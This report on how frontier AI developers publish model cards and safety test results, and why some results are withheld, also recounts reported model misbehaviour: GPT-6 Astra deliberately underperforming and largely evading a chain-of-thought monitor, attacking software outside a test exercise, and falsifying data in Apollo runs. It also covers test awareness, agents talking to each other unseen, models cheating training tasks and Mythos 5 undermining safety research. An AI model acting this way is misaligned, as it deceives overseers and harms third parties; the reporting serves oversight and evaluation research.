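The total score partly measures how much work a company put into the index. Wan and colleagues asked every company for a report on its practices, and compiled the information themselves for six that did not supply one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive, or that it published the information somewhere hard to find and did not point the researchers to it.

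The average had been 58 in 2024, but this fall is weaker evidence of declining transparency than it seems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had added indicators and "raise[d] the bar" for several others. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, this was the first edition to change the original indicators. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but none of them a year later. The new indicators are also unlikely to explain all of Meta's fall from 60 to 31, since Amazon lost only 2 points and Google 6.

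### Grades from a panel

The most recent of these efforts is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the index predates the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. They also surveyed the companies, and five of the nine responded.

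Seven experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew about. The institute gave them a grading scale but let them decide how much weight to give each indicator. It averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

In risk assessment, the domain closest to what a card reports, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four failed. The evidence the experts received shows more clearly what each company had published about its flagship model:

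| Subject | Companies that reported tests |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Automating AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Scheming or deception | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Manipulating people | Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Trials of how much the model helps people do harm | None |

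DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral are not in the table. Z.ai published a score for finding flaws in software, but presented it as an achievement rather than as part of a risk assessment.

Companies in the same row can differ a great deal in what they report. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI reported seven tests of its own for GPT-5.5, work by two outside evaluators and a reward programme for people who find ways round its safeguards. xAI reported scores and human baselines for Grok 4.1, but did not say which level of risk the model had reached.

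The last row is probably empty more because nobody ran trials with human participants on these models than because anyone withheld results. Anthropic sometimes skips such trials on purpose, although it had run some for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before the one in the index. Panoplia Laboratories had run one that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. OpenAI had not mentioned such a trial since its card for GPT-5.

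The overall grade is a poor measure of disclosure because it also covers matters such as military contracts, whistleblower protection and lobbying. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that published all its results could still lose marks for disagreeing with that policy.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models. Its objection could be fair for some of the indicators, but it is a weaker answer to the lack of published tests for dangerous capabilities, because a company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

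### Signs of a trend

The leading developers seem to report more than they did in early 2025. Meta is the clearest case. It gave no such scores for Llama 4, but spent more than 50 pages on severe risks in its 2026 report on Muse Spark. Meta compared the model with others and said that, without safeguards, Muse Spark reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

The evidence in the *AI Safety Index* also includes several details that STREAM asks for. For one test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the number of questions (108) and the size of the expert panel (19 people with PhDs). Meta described the tools its models could use and the number of attempts they had. The Index's panel did not apply STREAM's rubric, so these details do not show how many of the 23 criteria a 2026 card would meet. They also do not fill the most serious gap of 2025. Experts on the Index's panel still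 complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and left it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

The grades are weak evidence of a trend. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI fell from D to F, but the institute also added two indicators and a new expert. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to the grade boundary that one document lists it as both a C and a C+. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they had not measured this.

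### Why the scores do not fit on one scale

xAI's results show how little the scores have in common. Wan and colleagues gave the company 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best, at about 80%. The Future of Life Institute's panel failed it. All three verdicts came out within about eight months, and all three could be right.

Mamirov and colleagues rated how fully public documents covered each topic, and gave safety topics extra weight. xAI did well because it had written about refusals, attacks on its safeguards and dual-use risks. Wan and colleagues asked about a company's whole business, including training data and computing power, where a good safety section does not raise the score. The panel judged the quality of the evidence and the practices behind it, and one expert saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. STREAM measures the completeness of the method, and Reed and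 colleagues did not apply it to xAI.

The figures also measure different things. The 65% from Hugging Face is a share of cards, the 96.5% in *Evaluation Cards* is a share of results, and the 16 out of 23 is a share of criteria that at least one of three reports partly or fully met, so averaging them would be meaningless. Converting the panel's letter grades into percentages wouldn't help either, because each expert weighed the indicators differently.

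The groups also searched different documents. Reed and colleagues gave credit only for what was in a model's own report, while Mamirov and colleagues searched the whole public web. The Future of Life Institute credited Gemini 3.1 Pro with details from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer card, which contains much less detail, refers readers to it.

### The tests that nobody can count

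These counts all start from what developers chose to publish, so none measures selective disclosure directly. Suppose one developer runs ten tests and publishes four, with every detail STREAM lists. Another runs ten and publishes them all, but with only half the details. A checklist that scores each published test gives the first developer 100% and the second 50%, although the first withheld six results and the second withheld none.

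The first developer could even improve a mediocre score by dropping its worst-described test. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers how many tests the developer ran in total.

Missing information is just as hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It surveys companies partly to fill such gaps, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the latest survey.

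Chinese developers may have tested a model even if its public card leaves the results blank. Chinese rules require security assessments before some AI services launch, and companies give regulators information that the public may never see. But no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most severe risks, so these assessments may not include tests such as whether a model helps with biological weapons. An outsider would need a list of all DeepSeek's tests to find out whether the company has ever run one like that.

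## What do the cards of the strongest 2026 models give in figures and what in words?

Developers of the strongest 2026 models publish many numbers, but they mostly state their conclusions in words: whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether a new model is more dangerous than the one before.

### When the cards came out and what they cover

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.7 in April, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

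Meta seems to have taken longer to publish its report on Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 8 April and reported Meta's statement that it had evaluated the model extensively before deployment. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. Unless Meta had posted an earlier version, readers had only the launch material for almost three weeks. The gap was shorter for Muse Spark 1.3, which came out on 2 September according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) cited an evaluation report from Meta two days later.

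Google's timing is harder to check because Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, gives only the latest date for each card. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, reads "Updated 13 October 2026", which doesn't show whether the card came out with the model.

New models also arrive quickly. Anthropic has published a card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Meta has replaced Muse Spark 1.3 with a model called Muse Wonder, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. A search found no card for xAI's Grok 4.7, though xAI may have published one.

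All five companies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks but differ on what else counts as a severe risk. OpenAI adds AI self-improvement, and Meta adds loss of control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

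xAI changed its approach during the year. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, opens with the model's "safety profile" and names loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses. In the later card for Grok 4.6, xAI gives the main purpose as describing the model's capabilities, "to indicate where this model is most useful". The card still covers cyberattacks, biology and jailbreaks, but its list of safety topics no longer names loss of control or manipulation. Tests of either could come under the heading "behaviors", so xAI may not have dropped them.

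The table compares the Astra card with slightly older documents from the other four companies.

| Model | Severe risks covered include | Example of what is in figures | Example of what is in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biology scores, numbers of questions, expert baselines, thresholds | "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology |
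| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Biology scores, expert baseline, thresholds | May have crossed CB-1, has not crossed CB-2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research, manipulation | Full results in a separate report | 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level |
| Muse Spark | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | 3 of 20 evaluations affected by the model's awareness of being tested | "Acceptable" remaining risk |
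| Grok 4.6 | Cyberattacks, biology | 59.2% of dangerous biology tasks refused | Matches or beats other models on routine biology |

The entry on Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber result comes from a summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

### The same virology test with different pass marks

OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI's Astra scored 55.78% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. With the 322 questions OpenAI used, Astra's score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the results don't show which model is better at virology.

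Anthropic and OpenAI both compare their models with the same group of 36 virologists, but they set different thresholds. Anthropic uses the experts' average score, 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A model that scored 25% would be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's. The choice makes no difference for these two models, because both score far above either threshold.

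How a company counts refusals can change a model's score. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a helpful-only model. For the tests tied to its "High" threshold, OpenAI used a model trained to refuse, then also calculated the score with every refusal counted as correct. Counting refusals this way raises Astra's virology score to 63.11%. SecureBio ran the virology test on a pre-release version, excluded the questions the model refused, and got 57.8%.

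Counting refused questions as wrong assumes that the model knew none of the answers, and counting them as right assumes that it knew them all. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful because a model is more likely to refuse the most dangerous questions.

On another test, Astra's result depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI asked it 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by working in a laboratory. Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% threshold, but 90% with refusals counted as correct. Those scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI published both the 63.33% and the 90%; the first figure alone would have made Astra look much less capable than the experts. It also warned that the model's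 safety training had distorted some of the scores.

xAI treats refusals as a result in their own right. In a post about Grok 4.6, xAI reported that the model refused 59.2% of red-team biology tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones. It was the only model tested that scored above 50% on both. The 50% line is flattering, because a model that refused 95% of the dangerous tasks and completed 49% of the routine ones would fail it. Grok 4.6 also did not refuse about four in ten of the dangerous tasks. For LatchBio's tests of routine biology, xAI stated only that Grok was found to "match or exceed" other leading models in many kinds of work, and sent readers to another site for details.

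### How far Astra was from the next threshold

OpenAI found that Astra exceeded the threshold on three of its four tests for "High" biological capability, and decided as a precaution to treat the model as "High". It thinks two of those three tests may be saturated. On the fourth test, which involves repairing published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45.37%, below the 54% threshold, even with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI gives no rule in its biology chapter for how many of the four tests a model has to pass to count as "High".

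To rule out the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new. Astra missed the threshold on all four:

| Task | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how well variants of a gene-therapy virus package | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

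In 2025, Reed and colleagues found no report that specified a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion. OpenAI's thresholds come close to doing so, and readers can see how far the model was from each. But OpenAI calls them preliminary and writes that setting them "is difficult". It based the thresholds for the three new tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It does not say when it set the thresholds, so readers can't tell whether it had already seen any scores.

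OpenAI also reported two older tests one last time and explained why it was retiring them. In one of them the model has to find the single protein among five that binds to a target, without knowing that there is only one. Astra scored 0.0%, which looks reassuring. But OpenAI had discovered that some earlier versions of the model worked out the number from the phrase "single_true" in the test's own settings. (The leak should have made the test easier, so the zero remains odd.)

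### A perfect cyber score

Anthropic and OpenAI also both use two public tests of hacking ability, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that its new models "meet or exceed" Claude Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. As with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, readers can't tell from this how large the gain was. Such a phrase is reasonable in a summary if the body of the card gives the scores, though many readers will read only the summary.

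OpenAI reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice.

This number is less informative than OpenAI's comments on it. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the model had probably seen some of these flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to get full control. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

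OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which refers to "many" well-defended systems without giving a number. The vagueness does less harm than usual here because a mistaken "yes" leads to more safeguards than necessary. If OpenAI had concluded that Astra fell short, readers would have had good reason to ask how many systems count as "many".

### "Not more capable" than an earlier model

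Several companies base their conclusions about a new model on an older one. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. It had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic also concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond its most capable model.

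Meta uses similar reasoning for a version of Muse Spark that thinks for longer and runs several copies of itself at once. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that this version "retains the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark". Meta presumably means that the level of risk is the same. The literal wording tells readers little, because thresholds are part of the safety framework and don't change with a model's abilities. Meta also tested the new version in all three of its risk areas, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the comparison alone.

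The reasoning is sensible. If an older model was safe enough to release and a new one is no more capable, the new one is probably safe enough too, and the company can spend its time on more capable models. But a model that is no more capable "overall" can be worse at most things and still better at one dangerous thing. Small gains can also add up, so five models in a row can gain 15 points on a test while the company treats each 3-point gain as no real change.

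Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card says Google has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety", but refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about the model's limitations and acceptable uses. Referring back is fine for text that hasn't changed, but less helpful for safety results, where readers want to know what is different about the new model.

OpenAI often prints an older model's score beside the new model's, which makes a claim of "no change" easy to check. On the gene-therapy test, for example, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529. But OpenAI warns that it may have used later versions of the older models in its comparisons, so their scores may differ from those published at launch.

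Comparisons are hardest to check when the public can't use the older model. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before its card. Most people couldn't run their own tests on Mythos Preview, so they had to depend on Anthropic's account of it. That account also matters for models people can use, because in May Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with its most capable model, which would have been Mythos Preview.

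### Bad news in the Astra card

OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven main points about safety, and one of them, that the model has become harder to monitor, is clearly unfavourable. Monitoring depends partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about this reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model with this much control over its reasoning might more easily hide what it is doing.

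The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test of the same ability and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. These figures look much worse than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's apply to one range of reasoning lengths, and both organisations found that control gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. The more useful result is that both found a large increase from Sol to Astra.

OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment doesn't show that Astra does this without being told to. But it affects how much readers can trust the rest of the card, because they can rely on a low score on a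 dangerous-capability evaluation only if the model was trying. Few companies would be eager to publish evidence that they can't check this.

The seven points omit another bad result. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into them. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs. AISI cautions that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and is still studying how much that influenced the model.

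The full card describes this test at length, but the opening summary says only that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". That claim and AISI's findings can both be true. In OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. Still, people who read only the summary will get a better impression of Astra than people who read AISI's findings.

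Sometimes the words are more informative than the figures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days, and at one setting Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If OpenAI had printed the two rates without Apollo's opinion, the card would have been accurate but quite misleading, because the rates alone suggest a huge improvement.

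Meta reports that the model's awareness of being tested affected 3 of 20 evaluations. This figure can't be compared with Apollo's, because Apollo counted individual samples in which the model mentioned being tested, whether or not it then behaved differently.

OpenAI also points out some of its own gaps. In internal testing, it noticed that agents working for the same user communicated with each other, and it says none of its measurements capture this. According to the change log, it removed a chart on 9 September "to reduce confusion". Readers need an older copy of the card to see what the chart showed.

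### An outside review of Anthropic's card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. CAISS compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 versions, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models.

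CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, which depend on internal tools, private grading methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. When Simula wrote its summary, outsiders couldn't use either model at all, because Anthropic had shut both down to comply with a US export-control order. OpenAI and Google had similar reproducibility problems. Anthropic did better than either at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination (test questions that had leaked into the training data), but it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

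The more serious criticism is that Anthropic published Mythos 5's setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", in Simula's words. AISI had found that the model was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. It had also become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material it reads) and at handling conversations about self-harm. CAISS saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

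Simula's own summary has a similar weakness, since it reports the sevenfold rise without giving either rate. The criticism of Anthropic still seems fair, because people notice what is at the top of a long document. OpenAI put Astra's loss of monitorability at the top but made the same mistake with AISI's finding about attacks, which it left further down.

CAISS also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Outside testers may then record a low score without knowing that the model was held back. Anthropic later changed what appears to be the same safeguard. It writes in the card's change log that its safeguard for work on developing advanced language models now switches to an Opus model. It is unclear whether the criticism contributed to the change. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, xAI promises that it never silently downgrades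 its model, although outsiders would find this hard to check.

### Do longer cards tell readers more?

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, according to All Things How. The card for Claude 4 had 122 a year earlier. The extra length can make room for useful detail. Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1, at more than 110 pages, has appendices on sample sizes, confidence intervals and the test settings that Reuel and colleagues often found missing. Longer cards also have room for unfavourable details, such as AISI's supply-chain test and Apollo's doubts, that would not fit in two pages.

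But page counts are a poor guide to what a particular reader will find. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that Anthropic gave 16 of the Claude 4 card's 122 pages to biological and chemical risks and 2 to external evaluations, so a reader who mainly wanted outsiders' findings got little from the other 120.

The essential facts about a test don't take much space. OpenAI describes Astra's virology test in about 140 words. The description covers who wrote the questions, how many there were, how OpenAI graded the answers, how 36 experts did, what the threshold was and where it came from, and how Astra scored with and without its refusals. An example question would have improved it. Google could have fitted a paragraph like this into even its shortest cards.

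*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, suggests judging such documents less by their length than by whether a reader can follow the argument. The argument should run from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. Even a detailed and candid document can fail this test if a step is missing, because readers then have the company's judgement but only part of the evidence for it.

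The biology chapter of the Astra card meets this standard fairly well. Readers can see how the four scores lead to the "High" rating and its safeguards, and why OpenAI stopped short of "Critical". The cyber chapter is harder to follow because, although OpenAI describes its tests in great detail, no particular score corresponds to the "Critical" threshold.

Long cards also have a drawback, since most people will read only the summary. OpenAI publishes its safety overview of Astra as a separate page, and many readers will never open the full card. What OpenAI puts in those few paragraphs may therefore affect public understanding more than anything in the rest of the card.

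## What reasons are there for withholding a result, and how far does each go?

Developers give several reasons for leaving results out of their model cards. Each reason justifies withholding something, but a reason for withholding one detail of a test often doesn't apply to the others. A developer can publish or withhold six details separately: the test questions, the method, the score, the baseline, the threshold and the conclusion. For example, a question about growing a virus may be too dangerous to print, but the share of such questions that a model answered correctly is harmless.

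### Information that could help an attacker

One reason to withhold a result is information hazard, the risk that publishing true information will help someone do harm. Anthropic gave this reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), writing that some information about its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing AI that some readers had not thought of.

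The test questions are usually the most dangerous part of an evaluation to publish. A useful question about weapons often concerns a step where real attempts fail, so a full list would show an attacker which steps to prepare for. A description of the method can also be dangerous if it explains how testers got a model to give dangerous answers.

A score reveals much less than the test questions do. Knowing that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on SecureBio's virology test doesn't help anyone grow a virus. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their models' scores on that test without the questions. The human baseline is even safer to publish, because it describes virologists rather than the model. Hazardous questions are therefore seldom the reason for withholding a score.

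Epoch AI found that when the questions are kept secret, outsiders can't know exactly what some of the companies' biological tests measure. It still thought that Anthropic had been largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the tests at least made the danger plausible.

The risk of helping attackers is an even weaker reason for withholding a threshold than for withholding a score. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The blogger thezvi quoted these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Anthropic had already published how much the model helped, so an attacker would have gained little from also learning how much help would cross the threshold.

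### What the Frontier Model Forum would publish

The Forum sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers by who should see them. The first is public. The second is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. The third is private, for those directly responsible for the risk, usually the developer and the evaluator, and sometimes a government agency.

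| Detail | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | An example, with any hazards removed | Some hazardous examples | Private sets of questions |
| Method | Type of test, models, participants, how testers calculated the results | Full design, threat model, details of elicitation | Training data |
| Score | Accuracy, and full results on public benchmarks | Detailed analysis | Ways to exploit a particular model |
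| Baseline | Human performance | – | – |
| Threshold | No specific advice | No specific advice | No specific advice |
| Conclusion | Overall level of risk, with and without safeguards | Detailed interpretation of the risk | – |

The Forum recommends wider sharing only when a developer can be highly confident that it creates no hazard. Yet it puts scores and human baselines in the public tier, and says a baseline "likely would not exacerbate risks". It also recommends publishing an example question with the dangerous details removed. Information hazards are therefore a poor explanation for the missing human baseline in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for the missing example questions in the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues checked.

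The advice is least clear about thresholds. The Forum wants the overall level of risk to be public, but reserves "risk interpretation of evaluation results" for trusted networks. A developer could follow this advice by publishing a score and a rating but withholding the reasoning that connects them, so readers would not know what score would have changed the rating.

The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish the details of their elicitation. Many wanted them to, but the Forum found too little consensus for that and suggested sharing general facts instead, such as the number of hours spent. Reporting the hours is better than nothing, but a team can spend many hours on prompts that don't work.

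### When the score itself helps an attacker

The best argument for withholding a score is that it could help an attacker choose a model. The Forum advises against drawing undue attention to a model that is especially good at producing harmful information but has inadequate safeguards. In FAR.AI's comparison of GPT-4o and o1, someone seeking help with a chemical weapon would need only each model's chemistry score and rate of compliance to choose between them.

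The argument holds only when the model is capable and its safeguards are weak. A high score from a helpful-only version is of little use to someone who can get only the released model, which refuses. The argument also weakens after release, because attackers can try the model. The Forum says developers should name a model that is already public, so outside security experts can help fix the problem.

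But elsewhere in the same brief, the Forum says developers should not publish results showing that a particular model has an exploitable flaw which could greatly increase biological risks. A developer can mostly satisfy both recommendations by delaying publication. The Forum suggests keeping the details private until the developer has fixed the flaw, or for a set period such as 12 months. Delay works badly for models with public weights, because nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded.

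At most, this argument justifies withholding alarming scores. If a model can't help make a weapon, attackers who see its low score learn only that it won't help them make one. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, both because outsiders need to check the claim and because the evidence for it is less hazardous. But once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may decide to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

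An information hazard is thus a weak excuse for a card that reports "below the threshold" without a figure. (If every developer withheld only alarming scores, readers could also start to treat silence as a bad sign.)

### Keeping test questions out of training data

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluators may want to hide their questions even from the developer whose model they are testing, to prevent contamination. Their example is ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version, partly because running the test on OpenAI's servers could have exposed the fully private questions.

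This is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not their number, the score or the baseline. It hardly applies to a single example either. The virology test OpenAI gave Astra has 322 questions, so publishing one would use up about 0.3% of the test.

Preventing test questions from leaking is a reason to withhold details, and it is strongest for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Leaked questions can make the model look safer than it is, because it may have learned to refuse only those requests.

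Published grading rules can also spoil a test, since a developer may train its model to satisfy the rules without making it any safer. Withholding the rules doesn't prevent this if the developer wrote the test, because it already knows them. It could still have a reason to withhold them, since a detailed description on the web may end up in the training data of later models and help them recognise the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic already suspects its models notice tests more often than its researchers can detect.

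### Trade secrets and security

Anthropic also withholds commercially sensitive information, and gives computing power and training as examples. A competitor that learned how a model works could save a lot of money. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including improvements to a model's architecture, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

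Trade secrecy may justify withholding part of the method. For example, a developer may have found a way to generate many answers and combine them that raises scores on dangerous tasks as well as useful ones. But companies advertise their models' scores in coding and mathematics, and publishing a hacking score would reveal no more about how they built the model.

Bucknall and colleagues also describe a less respectable commercial motive for being vague about versions. A safer model may be less useful to customers, so a developer could gain by showing evaluators a safer version and selling a more useful one, and vagueness would make this easier. They don't accuse any company of doing this, but they suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would let people match a test to a product without revealing anything else about either.

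Security is a good reason to withhold the details of safeguards, because a precise description of a filter can help people get round it. But a safeguard's failure rate is less sensitive than the methods for defeating it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using to train its models, for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The report did not reveal how to exploit any of these flaws.

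A developer can also remove a few sensitive passages and publish the rest. Anthropic's public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 omits five passages that were in the version METR (2026) received. The report is long and the gaps are marked, so readers can still criticize most of its argument.

### Results that belong to someone else

Sometimes a developer isn't free to publish a result, or doesn't have it, as with the US government's nuclear-related tests of Anthropic's models. Government secrecy can cover everything from the questions to the score, so it goes further than the other reasons. Even then, a developer can usually name the agency and the general subject of the tests. It can also ask the agency for permission to publish a one-sentence conclusion.

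Private ownership of a test is a much weaker reason for withholding a result. SecureBio owns the virology test, but Anthropic and OpenAI still publish their results on it. A contract could forbid publication, but the developer could then say so.

### Results too fragile to publish

A small change to a test can change its result a lot, so a developer may worry that readers will take the number too seriously. Anthropic explained the problem in a post, *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), writing that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis.

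The length of the conversation also matters. If a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of messages, independently each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a five-message conversation is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The real chance could be higher, because people who want harmful information often start with innocent questions and escalate. Anthropic therefore tests whole conversations and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A card that gives the 2% figure without labelling it as a per-message rate could badly mislead readers.

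Anthropic doesn't use any of this as a reason to withhold scores. It recommends reporting the statistical uncertainty and documenting the settings so that others can repeat the test. The post is about how models behave, which Anthropic distinguishes from what they are capable of, but readers need this information about a fragile score from either kind of test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks for language models, similarly recommends statistical comparisons and an analysis of the model's errors.

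It is also inconsistent to withhold a fragile score but publish the conclusion drawn from it, because a score too unreliable to print is too unreliable to support "below the threshold". That statement may even mislead more than the number would, because it comes without a margin of error.

Qualitative summaries can contain mistakes of their own. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research, which used a survey as evidence, had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no remaining objections to how Anthropic presented the evidence, given the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

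Some scores are easy to misread even when the test is sound. For example, the biochemist Steph Batalis writes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a model may find errors that testers have added to a published laboratory protocol but be unable to work out why a real experiment failed. She wants people to ask what the test measured and which claims the result supports. Readers can't answer those questions without knowing the method.

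A score can also be useful for comparing models even if it poorly estimates how often they misbehave. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes a study of models that think a lot about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A developer that withheld these scores because the rates were inaccurate would also have withheld a useful comparison.

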